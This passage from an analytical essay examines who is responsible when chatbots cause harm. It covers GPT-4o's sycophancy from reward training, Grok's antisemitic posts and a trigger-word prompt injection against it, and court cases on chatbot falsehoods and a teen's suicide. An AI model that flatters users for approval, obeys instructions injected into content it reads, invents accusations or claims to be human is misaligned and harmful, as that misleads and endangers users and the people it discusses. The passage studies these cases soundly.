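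Luda had also given out names, addresses and bank account numbers, as Kim Bo-eun reported in *Kakao hit for mishandling customer data* (2021). In January the company had said that it removed names, phone numbers and addresses from the messages before using them, but the commission found that it had not done so before training the model. The commission also found 22 first names and 34 locations in messages that Scatter Lab had posted on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. It could be this exact because training data can be searched and counted. The people Luda insulted received an apology. In June 2025 a Seoul court ordered the company to pay the app users who had sued it up to 400,000 won each, roughly $300, according to Hogan Lovells' *Class Action Plaintiffs v. Scatter Lab*, which lists the judgment as under appeal.

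### GPT-4o and the users' thumbs

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind its chatbot ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users. Researchers call this sycophancy, which Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes as the single-minded pursuit of human approval. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually detailed account of how a company came to release a bad model. It reports that the model also endorsed users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

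OpenAI begins with a model that has learned to predict text and trains it on ideal answers. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies to a prompt, the company scores them with several reward signals, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The scoring criteria include whether a reply is correct, safe and helpful, and whether users like it. For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. It believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been "holding sycophancy in check".

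OpenAI has not published its formula, but a simple one shows how this can happen. Let w be the weight of the users' thumbs:

total score = (1 − w) × main score + w × thumbs score

Suppose an honest reply gets a main score of 0.9 and a thumbs score of 0.4, while a flattering reply gets 0.6 and 0.9. If the thumbs score has weight w and the main score has weight 1 − w, the honest reply's total is 0.9 − 0.5w and the flattering reply's is 0.6 + 0.3w. Training favours the honest reply when w is below 0.375 and the flattering one when w is above it. Raising w from 0.35 to 0.4 would therefore switch training from favouring the honest reply to favouring the flattering one, though a developer might consider it a small adjustment.

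Before release, OpenAI's new model did well on sets of standard questions, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. That trial was a poor check on flattery, because it partly measured the same thumbs-up ratings that OpenAI had just trained the model to earn. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy, although its published rules for the model discouraged it and staff had discussed the risk for some time. Some expert testers reported that the model felt "slightly off". OpenAI released it anyway because the trial users had responded well, and later wrote that this was "the wrong call".

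GPT-4o learned from its users more slowly than Tay did. Tay could repeat an insult seconds after someone typed it, whereas clicks on a thumb icon affected GPT-4o's weights only after OpenAI collected them, decided how much they should count, trained a new version and approved it. The users were also innocent, since someone who clicks on a thumb because a reply cheered her up has not lied or tried to corrupt the model. She resembles the pharmacy's customers who truthfully said that they took ibuprofen with warfarin and felt fine, the case in which a responsibility gap seemed most plausible. But OpenAI controlled how the clicks changed the model and could check each version before releasing it.

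OpenAI is therefore to blame for the model's general habit of flattery, though perhaps not very much. It tested the model in several ways, read the results in good faith and withdrew the update within days. But it was still at fault for not knowing about the flattery, because it knew of the risk and a test would have cost little compared with training the model. It is harder to say whether OpenAI is to blame for what one flattered person then did. People have since sued the company over deaths they link to GPT-4o.

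OpenAI finished releasing the update on a Friday and could see by Sunday that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced much of the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier model, which took about a day. It promised to test for sycophancy and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when users like the model. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first statement on the episode, had also described a plan to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That would help with users who tire of compliments, but flattery can keep some people satisfied for years.

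### Grok and the lines xAI found

Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's AI company xAI, answers people publicly on X, formerly Twitter. On 8 July 2025 it called itself "MechaHitler". It mocked an account holder's Jewish surname, and when a user asked which historical figure could best deal with the problem, it named Hitler, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). Jewish Insider reported that Grok also gave detailed suggestions for breaking into an X user's house and sexually assaulting him.

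Late that Friday xAI apologised and gave an explanation, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes at length. A code change on the night of 7 July had switched some old instructions back on for 16 hours. To find the harmful ones, the company ran ablations, in which engineers remove one part at a time and see whether the behaviour stops. They identified three passages. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", another was an instruction to understand the tone and context of a post and "Reflect that in your response", and the third was an instruction to reply "just like a human" and "keep it engaging".

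On their own, two of these instructions could come from a customer service manual. They worked badly because Grok computed its replies from text that included other people's posts. An instruction to match the tone makes friendly replies more likely in a friendly thread, but also makes hateful replies more likely in a thread started by neo-Nazis.

There are good reasons to doubt that this is the whole explanation. Simon Willison, an independent AI researcher, at first suspected a different instruction, which xAI had added that weekend and published. Under it, Grok was not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims if they were well substantiated. The lines that xAI eventually blamed appear nowhere in the history of its published prompts, so outsiders could not have found them, although the company had promised in May to publish every system prompt. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's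 AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*, the revised prompts still encourage politically incorrect claims but now call for empirical evidence.

The companies' experiments also did not account for the model itself. In August xAI's head of legal affairs, Lily Lim, told members of Congress that the fault was "a bug, plain and simple" and had not come from the underlying model. But Musk had written that his team had spent hours on the system prompt but there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level", as News From The States reported. Ian Bicking, whom Willison quotes, pointed out that a small change to the prompt does not push other companies' models into Nazism and fantasies of rape.

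An ablation cannot settle this disagreement. If xAI's engineers removed the lines and kept the model the same, they showed that the lines were needed for the behaviour. To find out whether the model was needed too, they would have had to give the same lines to a different model. Engadget's *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'* quotes an expert who found the cause hard to establish without knowing the training data, which xAI has not described in any detail. Czopek (2025) concluded in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* that Grok's training and the material it draws on both probably contributed.

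Ratings may also have mattered. *xAI blames unnamed, unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing "white genocide" into conversations* reports that *Business Insider* saw internal documents in which xAI advised the people who label its training examples to mark any that expressed "woke ideology". In the same documents, xAI advised them to avoid racism and antisemitism, so the documents do not show that the company wanted what its chatbot produced in July.

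### Grok beside Tay

The two failures look almost identical from outside. Both bots praised Hitler on the same social network, for about 16 hours, and both makers apologised while pointing to the users' role. Peter Lee of Microsoft wrote of a coordinated attack, and Musk wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". In both cases, the users' actions only partly explain what happened. Neo-Nazi accounts goaded Grok, but it also produced some antisemitic posts unprompted, and the historian Angus Johnston disputed that people had simply manipulated it, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *xAI apologizes for Grok's extremist antisemitic posts*.

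A user who typed "repeat after me" to Tay chose every word of the tweet, while the user who asked Grok about historical figures chose only the question. The Grok user presumably hoped for the answer he got and is to blame for trying to elicit it, but he is less to blame than someone who dictated a slur to Tay. That makes it harder for xAI to shift its share of the blame onto him.

The biggest difference between the cases is that xAI could repeat the event. It had the fixed model, the instructions and the thread, so its engineers could run the same conversation with and without a given line of the instructions. Microsoft could have done this with Tay's learned tweets only if it had saved a copy of the bot at the time of each tweet. Even then, it would have had to search thousands of strangers' messages for the ones that mattered, while xAI had a few pages of its own text to check.

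The contrast is less clear for the tweets that users dictated to Tay. Those also came from a written rule, and Microsoft could presumably have named it quickly. It never did, so part of the difference lies in what the companies chose to publish. xAI also answered a letter from members of Congress. That brings it closer than Microsoft to accountability in Bovens's sense, although those members could do little to xAI if they disliked the answer.

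xAI has identified the lines but not who wrote them or who approved the change to the code. "Bug" is also a generous word, and Nissenbaum's complaint about treating bugs as natural hazards applies here. The company may well have switched the old instructions on by accident, but someone wrote them on purpose and wanted the bot to be engaging even if it gave offence.

A similar incident had occurred in May 2025, when Grok brought up false claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. According to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses*, xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt and promised stricter reviews and a round-the-clock monitoring team. Having promised to review every change to its prompts, xAI cannot easily claim that harm from another change eight weeks later was unforeseeable. In the U.S. Senate's *Task Force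 Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), lawmakers asked whether tests before the July update had shown any warning signs. Lim told the House members that xAI runs "extensive evaluations" before any update. Either nobody ran those evaluations on this change, or they failed to catch an instruction to copy the tone of strangers on X.

### What still changes after release

Matthias could accept all this and still argue that developers cannot fully predict what a learning system will do. xAI's engineers could have studied the three passages closely without predicting the word "MechaHitler". Even afterwards, OpenAI could write only that each of its changes "may have played a part", since each had looked beneficial when tested alone. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that models do not precisely understand their system prompts and are still predicting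 the next word. A developer who writes an instruction makes some replies more likely, but has less control than one who writes a script.

But not every kind of unpredictability excuses a developer. Ten separate changes to a model can be combined in 1,024 ways, and no company will test them all, but a company needs to test only the combination it is about to release.

Long conversations and stored memories have also brought back change after release. In a long conversation, the user's messages gradually make up most of the text from which the model computes its replies, so a bot that behaves well for ten minutes may behave differently after three hours. Memory carries this effect into later conversations. OpenAI found cases in which stored memories made GPT-4o's flattery worse, though it had no evidence that they generally did. A test that always starts with a blank memory would miss those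 cases.

A bot that searches the internet can change even without a memory. After the July posts, people joked widely about "MechaHitler". When somebody asked the next version, Grok 4, for its surname, it searched online, found the jokes, and answered "MechaHitler". No one had altered its weights, and the users who spread the joke were not trying to teach it anything. xAI responded by adding another written instruction, that Grok should not trust outside sources about its own identity.

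People can exploit this deliberately. In February 2025, Fabian Stelzer found that if anyone tweeted an invented word with some instructions, Grok would follow the instructions whenever another user mentioned the word. Security specialists call this indirect prompt injection. It gives strangers much the same power over a fixed model as they had over Tay, and Willison called X one of the most hostile environments he could imagine for prompt injection. Two months before Stelzer's finding, xAI had received a detailed report on related weaknesses and had closed every item as "Informational". By July, the company had ample warning that posts on X could steer its bot.

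These newer kinds of drift are still easier to investigate than Tay's. Everything that reaches a fixed model is text, whether an old message, a stored note or a tweet, so a company can keep a copy of what the model received before each reply. But such a log would contain people's private conversations, and Scatter Lab got into trouble for reusing a store of those. A company would have to tell users about the log, limit who can read it and delete it after a while, and deleting it limits how far back an investigator can look.

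Developers have also made some progress in looking inside the model. Anthropic, another AI company, found the parts of its model Claude that represent the Golden Gate Bridge and amplified them. Claude then brought the bridge into love stories and descriptions of itself. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* takes this as evidence that chatbots ultimately express what their creators tell them to. It is better evidence against Matthias's claim that people can find out what a neural network has learned only by feeding it test cases. But finding one concept is far from explaining why a model recommended ibuprofen to one customer.

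A company can edit a chatbot's prompt in minutes and restore an old version of the model in a day. It is harder to remove a false claim about a drug from the weights without making the model less accurate about other drugs, as experiments on forgetting by O'Neill and colleagues suggest. The pharmacy would do better to block the question until its supplier had a new model.

### When a company could not have known

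A company that says it could not have known may mean only that it did not foresee the chatbot's exact reply. That excuses very little if the company had reason to expect the same general kind of harm. Kim expected people to abuse Luda, OpenAI's staff had discussed sycophancy, and xAI had already reversed one bad change to Grok's prompt.

The claim is more interesting when it means that the company had looked for faults of this kind and found none. Its truth then depends on the tests. Suppose the pharmacy's software firm had asked the model 2,000 questions about drug combinations, had a pharmacist check the answers, and found no errors. By a common statistical rule of thumb, it could be 95% confident that the true error rate on such questions was below 3 in 2,000, or 0.15%. If the customer then got the wrong answer about warfarin, the firm could fairly say that it had made an effort to find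 out. It could not say so if all 2,000 questions were in textbook English but its customers typed half-sentences on their phones, because it would not have tested the kind of question they ask.

A company that keeps logs also cannot claim ignorance for long. OpenAI may not have known on Friday that its update was harmful, but it knew by Sunday, and it would have been far more to blame if it had waited until the following month. By xAI's own account, its staff noticed the hateful posts on the morning of 8 July, but the faulty instructions stayed in force until about three in the afternoon. For at least three hours, the company knew that its bot was posting hatred and let it continue while engineers looked for the cause. It could have switched the bot off first, so it is easier to blame xAI for the posts made during those hours than for the first one.

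A firm that keeps logs but never reads them is to blame for its own ignorance, like John, who threw away the operating booklet for the treadmill. If the pharmacy's bot gave the wrong answer about warfarin on Monday and another customer followed the same advice on Thursday, the fact that nobody had read Monday's log hardly excuses the pharmacy.

The pharmacy may have a better excuse. OpenAI did not announce its April update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle. If a developer did the same with a model that other companies had built on, a pharmacy that had carefully tested its bot in March would be running a different one in April without knowing it. A large chain has the bargaining power to reduce this risk by insisting on a fixed version and notice of any change. An independent chemist probably doesn't, so more of the blame would belong to the developer that changed the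 model without telling him.

If we blamed companies only for what their documents prove they knew, their safest policy would be to test little and write nothing down. OpenAI published its testers' doubts, and critics can now quote them, whereas a company that employs no testers leaves no such record. In Carro and Lagnado's experiments, however, mock judges blamed a developer that had skipped its tests about as much as one that had ignored the results.

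## When the chatbot speaks for the company: false statements in court, 2024 to 2026

Carro and Lagnado's mock judges could assign a developer any amount of blame, but a real court first has to decide whether the person suing has a recognised kind of claim. Each kind has its own rules about what the company must have known or done.

A customer who relied on false information can sue for negligent misrepresentation. She has to prove that the company owed her a duty of care, that it carelessly told her something untrue or misleading, and that she suffered a loss because she reasonably relied on what it told her. The pharmacy's customer could probably prove everything except carelessness, which would depend on how the software firm and the pharmacy had tested the bot.

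Under consumer protection law, it often matters less whether the company was careful. The FTC's argument against Ashley Madison's owner required only that the messages misled customers, whether a person or a program wrote them. But regulators bring many of these cases, and they are unlikely to pursue one over a single customer's refund.

Defamation law protects the person a false statement is about, who may never have used the chatbot. The statement must be the kind that damages a reputation, and it must have reached someone else. American courts also require fault: a private person usually has to show at least negligence, while a public figure has to show "actual malice", which means that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was.

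### Air Canada's bereavement fares

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver and asked its chatbot about the airline's reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The bot replied that a passenger who had already travelled could still claim the lower fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to another page of the website, where the airline's policy ruled out claims made after travel.

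Moffatt bought two one-way tickets at full price and applied for the refund within a week. In February 2023 an Air Canada employee admitted that the bot had used "misleading words" but pointed to the link. The airline offered a $200 coupon, which Moffatt did not accept. The dispute went to the Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims in British Columbia. Its decision, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), has become the best-known ruling on a chatbot's false statement.

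Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including the chatbot, but gave no reason. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean that the bot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", which he called "a remarkable submission". News stories often attribute the "separate legal entity" phrase to the airline, but the words were Rivers's own. The argument would have failed for a human agent too, because employers are normally liable for what their staff tell customers at work.

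Rivers replied that the chatbot was just a part of Air Canada's website, and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site. Air Canada had not explained why a customer should trust one page more than the bot, or check one part of the site against another. He awarded $650.88 in damages, and interest and fees brought the total to $812.02. (Two slips of $10 in his arithmetic left Moffatt $20 short.)

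The tribunal never learned what kind of chatbot Moffatt had used, because Air Canada did not say. Moffatt used it some weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so it may well have been a scripted bot with an outdated or badly written line, although many people cite the case as an example of a language model inventing things. Sookman (2024) writes that earlier law had concentrated on pre-programmed automated tools and that the decision in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* extended it by a small step.

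Rivers could decide the case without knowing whether the chatbot was scripted or used a language model, because most of what Moffatt had to prove concerned the airline's dealings with a customer, which were the same either way. The exception was carelessness. If the chatbot was scripted, an employee could have found the false line by comparing the script with the policy page. A language model has no script to check, so reasonable care would have meant testing it with many questions or restricting it to quoting the page. Rivers found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care but did not describe what reasonable care would have been. If the airline had produced records of thorough tests, he would have had to decide whether a wrong answer could still count as careless.

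The legal scholar Steve Hedley, writing in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149* (2024), similarly called the ruling a low-level decision that analysed the problem rather superficially. Business Law Today also points out that it does not come from a court. The airline presented its case badly. It relied on terms in its contract with passengers without supplying a copy, so Rivers never had to consider whether those terms would have protected the airline. Still, the result seems right, because Air Canada wrote the policy and chose the bot, and Moffatt had no way of knowing that the bot's answer contradicted the policy.

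### ChatGPT and the radio host

In 2023 the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, an American gun-rights group. ChatGPT first replied that it could not open the link he gave it. After further questions, it replied that the suit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling the foundation's money. The suit had nothing to do with Walters. According to the ABA Journal, Riehl established within about an hour and a half that the accusation was false, and he never published it.

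Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia. The Superior Court of Gwinnett County denied OpenAI's motion to dismiss without giving reasons (*Order Denying Defendant's Motion to Dismiss Plaintiff's Amended Complaint*). In May 2025, after both sides had gathered evidence, Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI on three separate grounds. Goldman quotes her order at length in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*.

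Cason held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the answer as a statement of fact. OpenAI had repeatedly warned him that ChatGPT makes mistakes, he knew from experience that it produced "flat-out fictional responses", and the lawsuit was more recent than the model's data. Riehl had not believed the accusation.

Defamation harms people through what others believe about them, so a warning that keeps a reader from believing a false statement also protects the person it is about. That is a reason to count the warnings to Riehl against Walters, even though Walters had not agreed to anything. But the reasoning holds only if the warning works. Riehl was unusually well placed to doubt what he read, since he sat on the foundation's board and Walters was one of its spokesmen. An employer who looked up Walters's name might have seen the same warnings and still believed the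 chatbot. Goldman observes that if general warnings were enough to defeat a claim, suits of this kind would be pointless.

Clay Calvert, writing for AEI, a Washington think tank, thinks the ruling encourages companies to be open about their products' faults. It probably does, but adding a warning also costs them much less than making a model more accurate.

Walters presented no evidence of what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done, or that OpenAI had done less. He argued instead that OpenAI was negligent to release ChatGPT at all, knowing it would invent things. Cason answered that this would amount to strict liability, because a developer would have to pay for every mistake "no matter the care it took". She also found that Walters was a public figure and that OpenAI had not acted with actual malice. Nobody had shown that anyone at OpenAI could have known that this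 answer would probably be false. OpenAI's expert described its efforts to reduce such errors as "industry-leading", and Walters called no one to contradict him.

Matthias had likewise dismissed the idea that knowing a machine's error rate makes its maker responsible for a particular error. Cason's reason is better than his, since every newspaper knows that some of its stories will turn out wrong, and we do not call it negligent for printing the next edition. But knowledge of an error rate matters a good deal when an easy precaution was available. According to Law360's *Amicus Warns Against Immunity, Lays Out Path Forward In ChatGPT Defamation Case*, an outside brief to the court suggested asking whether Walters had identified a design decision that would have prevented the false answer. One fairly obvious candidate is that OpenAI might have trained ChatGPT not to describe a document it had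 failed to open, since ChatGPT had just reported that it could not open the link. To win on this point, Walters would have needed an expert to testify that such a safeguard was feasible.

The court judged OpenAI by the industry's standard, but Goldman notices that OpenAI is so large that it more or less sets that standard. Salge and Berente's best-practice test for bot makers has the same weakness.

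**Damages.** Walters admitted that the false accusation had not harmed him. He could not claim punitive damages because he had never asked OpenAI for a retraction. Courts sometimes presume that a defamatory statement did harm, but his admission ruled that out. He would also have needed to prove actual malice, because the statement involved a matter of public concern.

Each ground was enough to end the case, so the ruling is a poor guide to what would happen to a plaintiff who had an expert witness, had lost a job and could show that a reader believed the false statement. According to Knowing Machines' *Walters v. OpenAI*, OpenAI also tried a much broader defence, suggesting that ChatGPT's outputs can never really count as statements of fact because they are "probabilistic". That confuses how a sentence was produced with what it means. A reader sees a claim that a named man stole money, and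 the claim is false whether its author was certain, guessing or computing the probability of the next word. ChatGPT's correct answers come from the same process, and OpenAI presumably wants people to take those as facts.

### Google after a warning

The activist and filmmaker Robby Starbuck had a stronger claim than Walters in one respect, because he says he warned the company first. In December 2023 he complained publicly that Bard, Google's first chatbot based on a language model, had tied him to a white supremacist. A Google employee contacted him that day, but in February 2024 she told him she had tried to help without success and had resigned. He wrote to Google's legal department on 31 July and 12 August 2025. He alleges that between 14 August and 17 October, Google's AI tools produced 22 false statements about him, including invented accusations of sexual assault and an invented shooting.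 Google has not argued that any of them is true.

Starbuck sued Google in Delaware for $15 million. His first such suit, against Meta, settled in August 2025 without a ruling on the law. PPC Land's *Activist sues Google over AI-generated false claims in second tech lawsuit* quotes a Google spokesman as saying the claims mostly concerned errors by Bard "that we addressed in 2023". That does not address the lawsuit, because all 22 statements date from 2025.

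On 24 July 2026, Judge Adams of the Delaware Superior Court refused to dismiss *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*. At this stage a Delaware judge assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true and asks only whether he could conceivably win, so the ruling was not a finding that Google had done anything wrong. Google had also accepted, for the purposes of its motion, that an AI's output can be defamatory. The case now moves to discovery, in which each side has to give the other its evidence.

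Google relied on *Walters*, but Adams found that it did not help, for two reasons. Cason had ruled after seeing which warnings Riehl received and hearing from an expert, but nobody had yet shown which warnings Google's users saw. Walters also had no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known the output was false, but Starbuck alleges that he told Google. It could be evidence of actual malice if his letters described these statements and the people responsible received them and did nothing. Adams had not seen the letters and did not know what they contained.

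Even with the letters, Starbuck faces a legal version of the problem of many hands. To prove a company's state of mind, a plaintiff must prove the state of mind of the particular people responsible for the publication. At a newspaper, that might be the editor who approved the article. Nobody at Google approved any of the 22 statements, so Starbuck must find someone who knew the tools were producing them and had the power to stop it. Adams noted that managing such tools is a team effort and would not assume that the legal department was uninvolved.

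Some of his other evidence looks weak. He says that Google's AI admitted to having given false statements about him to 2,843,917 users, and to a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whom Google's executives dislike. Google objected that he cannot accuse its AI of making things up and then rely on its admissions. Adams allowed both allegations because they were possible, which is all that Delaware requires at this stage. But a model that can invent a criminal record can also invent a number of users, and its account of why Google built it in a certain way is not first-hand evidence. Google's logs would be far better evidence.

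### A German court calls the words Google's own

Defamation suits for money usually depend on fault, but some victims mainly want the statement removed. German law lets them ask a court for that without proving fault.

In January 2026, two related publishing companies in Munich discovered false statements about their business in Google's AI Overview, a summary that a generative model writes from search results. The overview appeared when someone searched for their business name with the German word for "scam", a combination that Google's autocomplete suggested. It began with "Yes", described the business as known for dubious practices, and included the accusation that it lured customers into subscriptions. The model had confused the publishers with other firms, and the first source listed was a law firm's warning about someone else.

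The regional court in Munich, LG München I (2026), ordered Google on 28 May to stop making most of these claims or face a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. Google had argued that it only displayed other people's information, as it does with ordinary search results, which a search engine has to remove only after someone reports an obvious violation. The judges disagreed because the overview had its own wording, structure and advice, and included statements about connections that appeared on none of the linked pages. They held that the statements were Google's own, since Google had introduced the AI and offered it to users, and only Google could influence the algorithms.

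The judges also considered what would happen if they accepted Google's argument. The publishers could not have sued the linked websites, which had never made the accusation, and Google would have had to act only on obvious violations. The judges counted this gap in the publishers' legal protection as a reason to reject the argument. The gap resembles the one Matthias described, but the court could close it without deciding that anyone at Google was to blame, because it was only ordering the company to stop. If the publishers had asked for compensation, German law would have required them to show at least negligence.

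Google's lawyers said that users know not to trust an AI blindly and can follow the links. The judges replied that the chance to disprove a statement does not free whoever made it from liability. The overview could be understood on its own and gave no hint that it might be unreliable, whereas ChatGPT had repeatedly warned Riehl. The judges also said that a summary would be much less useful if everyone had to check all its sources.

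In *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, Vetrugno (2026) considers the theory of liability unusual but the falsehood ordinary. The theory may not last, since the order is interim and, according to Security Management, Google said it would appeal. The judges also did not decide whether a company must check an overview only after a complaint, because the publishers had complained by email and then through Google's online form, and a similar text had still appeared eight days after the first letter.

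### Unpredictability as an excuse

Courts seem more willing to treat a chatbot's words as the company's when the company uses the bot to deal with its own customers. When a general-purpose model invents something about a third person who then seeks damages, American judges ask what the model's maker knew and did. The Munich case does not fit this division, because the publishers were third parties and the court still held Google responsible for the words, though Google only had to withdraw them.

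The outcomes of Moffatt and Walters differ partly because of how the parties fought the cases. Both plaintiffs had to prove carelessness. Air Canada, with less than $900 at stake, sent an employee to argue its case and offered no evidence that it had taken care, while OpenAI brought an expert whose evidence Walters did not rebut. If Air Canada had offered unrebutted evidence of care and OpenAI had offered none, both cases might have ended differently.

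If Air Canada had used a language model and argued that nobody could have predicted its answer about bereavement fares, the argument would hardly have helped. The airline had a duty to take care that its customers got accurate information, and it could have used a more predictable tool, such as a bot that only quoted the policy page. A company that uses an unpredictable program to explain its prices chooses to take that risk, and it saves money on staff by doing so. A very careful company might still escape a negligence claim, but the customer could then have a better claim under consumer protection law.

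The excuse works better against third parties, at least at first. OpenAI had no particular reason to think about Mark Walters before Riehl typed his question. If an OpenAI employee had written the accusation into a script, Walters could have asked what she knew and whether she had checked it, but a model generated it, so there was no such employee. Whether a bot follows a script or generates its own text therefore matters little when it misleads a customer, but a great deal when it defames someone in the United States.

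After a complaint, the excuse depends on what exactly the company needed to foresee. Starbuck's 22 statements differ a good deal, and nobody could have predicted an invented shooting from a letter about an invented conviction. If a company must have known of the exact statement, it can use the excuse again each time its model produces a new one. It makes more sense to ask whether Google knew that its tools kept inventing crimes for Starbuck. If it did, it could have stopped them from answering questions about him and crime until it had fixed the fault. But a politician with a real conviction might send the same letter to keep voters from hearing about it, so a company should check a complaint before acting on it. That should not take long when the chatbot's sources are fabricated.

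In Munich, the unpredictability of Google's overviews even counted against the company. By the time of the hearing the overviews had changed, and one now warned readers not to confuse the publisher with a dubious firm. Google argued that there was no longer any danger of the old accusations being repeated. The judges replied that the publishers still needed the order because Google could not rule out its algorithms producing the accusations again.

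The pharmacy in our example would have to answer its customer's claim, as Air Canada did. It might want to pass the claim on to the software firm that sold it the bot, or to the larger developer whose model the firm had probably used. Terms like OpenAI's would make that difficult, because they require users to "evaluate Output for accuracy". One of the companies that sold the advice probably agreed to do that checking, although the customer in hospital never did.

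## Injury and death: chatbots under product liability law, 2024 to 2026

The law has separate rules for products that injure people, so the pharmacy's customer, who ended up in hospital, could argue that the chatbot was a defective product, like a heater that catches fire. Since 2024, American families have made this argument against the makers of chatbots that their relatives were using before they died. The European Union has rewritten its product liability law to cover software.

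### Negligence and strict liability

A negligence claim is about what the company did. The plaintiff has to prove that the company owed her a duty of care, fell short of it and so caused her injury. American lawyers often explain the second step with a formula from Judge Learned Hand, under which a company is careless if it omits a precaution when

B < P × L

Here B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of that harm. Suppose the pharmacy's bot answers 5,000 questions a year about drug combinations and gets one in a thousand wrong. If one wrong answer in ten puts somebody in hospital, at a cost of $60,000, the expected harm is $30,000 a year. If the firm could have avoided that harm by paying a pharmacist $20,000 a year to take those questions, it was careless not to. Courts rarely have such exact figures, but they weigh the same things.

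Under strict liability, the plaintiff doesn't have to prove carelessness, only that the product was defective and that the defect injured her. The defect may be in a single item, such as a cracked bottle, or in the design, such as glass that is too thin in every bottle. A product can also be defective because it lacks a warning. A language model with fixed weights is the same for every customer, so a dangerous answer probably reflects its design, even if only one customer receives it.

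Strict liability is the normal rule for defective products, although Judge Cason refused to apply it to OpenAI in Mark Walters's defamation suit. But deciding whether a design is defective involves some of the same questions as deciding whether a company was negligent. In California, where many of the suits against OpenAI are, a plaintiff can show that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. She can also show that the design caused her injury, and the company then has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

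But judges do not usually treat information as a product. In 1991 a US appeals court rejected the claims of two mushroom hunters who needed liver transplants after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms. The court treated the book as a product but not the advice in it. If a chatbot's sentences are like that advice, the pharmacy's customer would lose a strict liability claim too. Lawyers therefore look for a fault in the program that they can describe without relying on any one sentence, such as a missing age check or a tendency to agree with the user. They also plead negligence in case a judge decides that the chatbot is not a product. Tech Justice Law Project's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) is typical, with claims for defective design and failure to warn under both strict liability and negligence.

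### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old boy in Florida, downloaded Character.AI, an app for chatting with invented characters, in April 2023. He mostly chose characters from *Game of Thrones*, and wrote in his journal that he could not go a day without one of them, Daenerys. His parents noticed that he had become withdrawn and took him to a therapist, who did not know about the app and suspected social media. In February 2024 he told the Daenerys chatbot that he could come home to her right away, and it encouraged him to, moments before he killed himself.

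His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, along with its two founders and Google. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida let nearly all of her claims continue. The defendants had asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the case before any evidence came in, so she had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true. Her order, filed on 21 May 2025, did not decide whether they were.

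Garcia alleged that the characters stuttered, wrote "Uhm" and displayed the dots that show someone is typing. Many insisted they were real people when users asked. The app did not check users' ages, and users could not report problems or exclude indecent content. Until August 2024, it was rated suitable for twelve-year-olds.

Conway had to decide whether Character.AI was a product. She drew on a Florida case about a Lyft driver who hit someone, allegedly because the Lyft app had distracted him. The judge there treated the app as a product because the complaint was about how the app worked, not any idea it conveyed. Conway ruled that Character.AI was likewise a product so far as Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". She reasoned that conversations may have harmed Sewell, but the alleged design defects made those conversations possible.

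She also found that the defendants owed Sewell a duty of care. Florida law imposes one on anyone who creates a "generalized and foreseeable risk" of harming others and can control that risk. This standard takes the broader of the two views of foresight that philosophers dispute. Garcia had to show only that releasing the app put people like her son at risk, not that anyone at the company could have predicted what Daenerys would write.

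The claims against Google also went ahead. Character Technologies' founders had built an earlier chatbot model at Google, which declined to release it, citing its safety policies. They left in 2021 to start their own company, and in 2024 Google licensed that company's technology in a $2.7 billion deal and hired them back. Conway accepted that Google might be liable as the maker of a component, or for knowingly helping to put a defective product on the market. Goldman worries in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that any company that supplies a model for someone else's chatbot could now be strictly liable for harm the chatbot causes. But the order is narrower, because Conway wrote that it would not be enough if Character Technologies had merely used technology like Google's. She relied on allegations that Google had contributed its own technology and supplied computing services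 without which the app could not have existed. The order could still matter to the developer that sold a model to the pharmacy's software firm.

Conway dismissed only the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress. In Florida that claim typically requires offensive physical contact, and the conduct must be aimed at the plaintiff or happen in front of her. Sewell interacted with the characters only through a screen, and his mother, Garcia, was not there. She could still claim that the company had deceived her son with characters that insisted they were real, as Meta's chatbot Billie later did with Thongbue Wongbandue.

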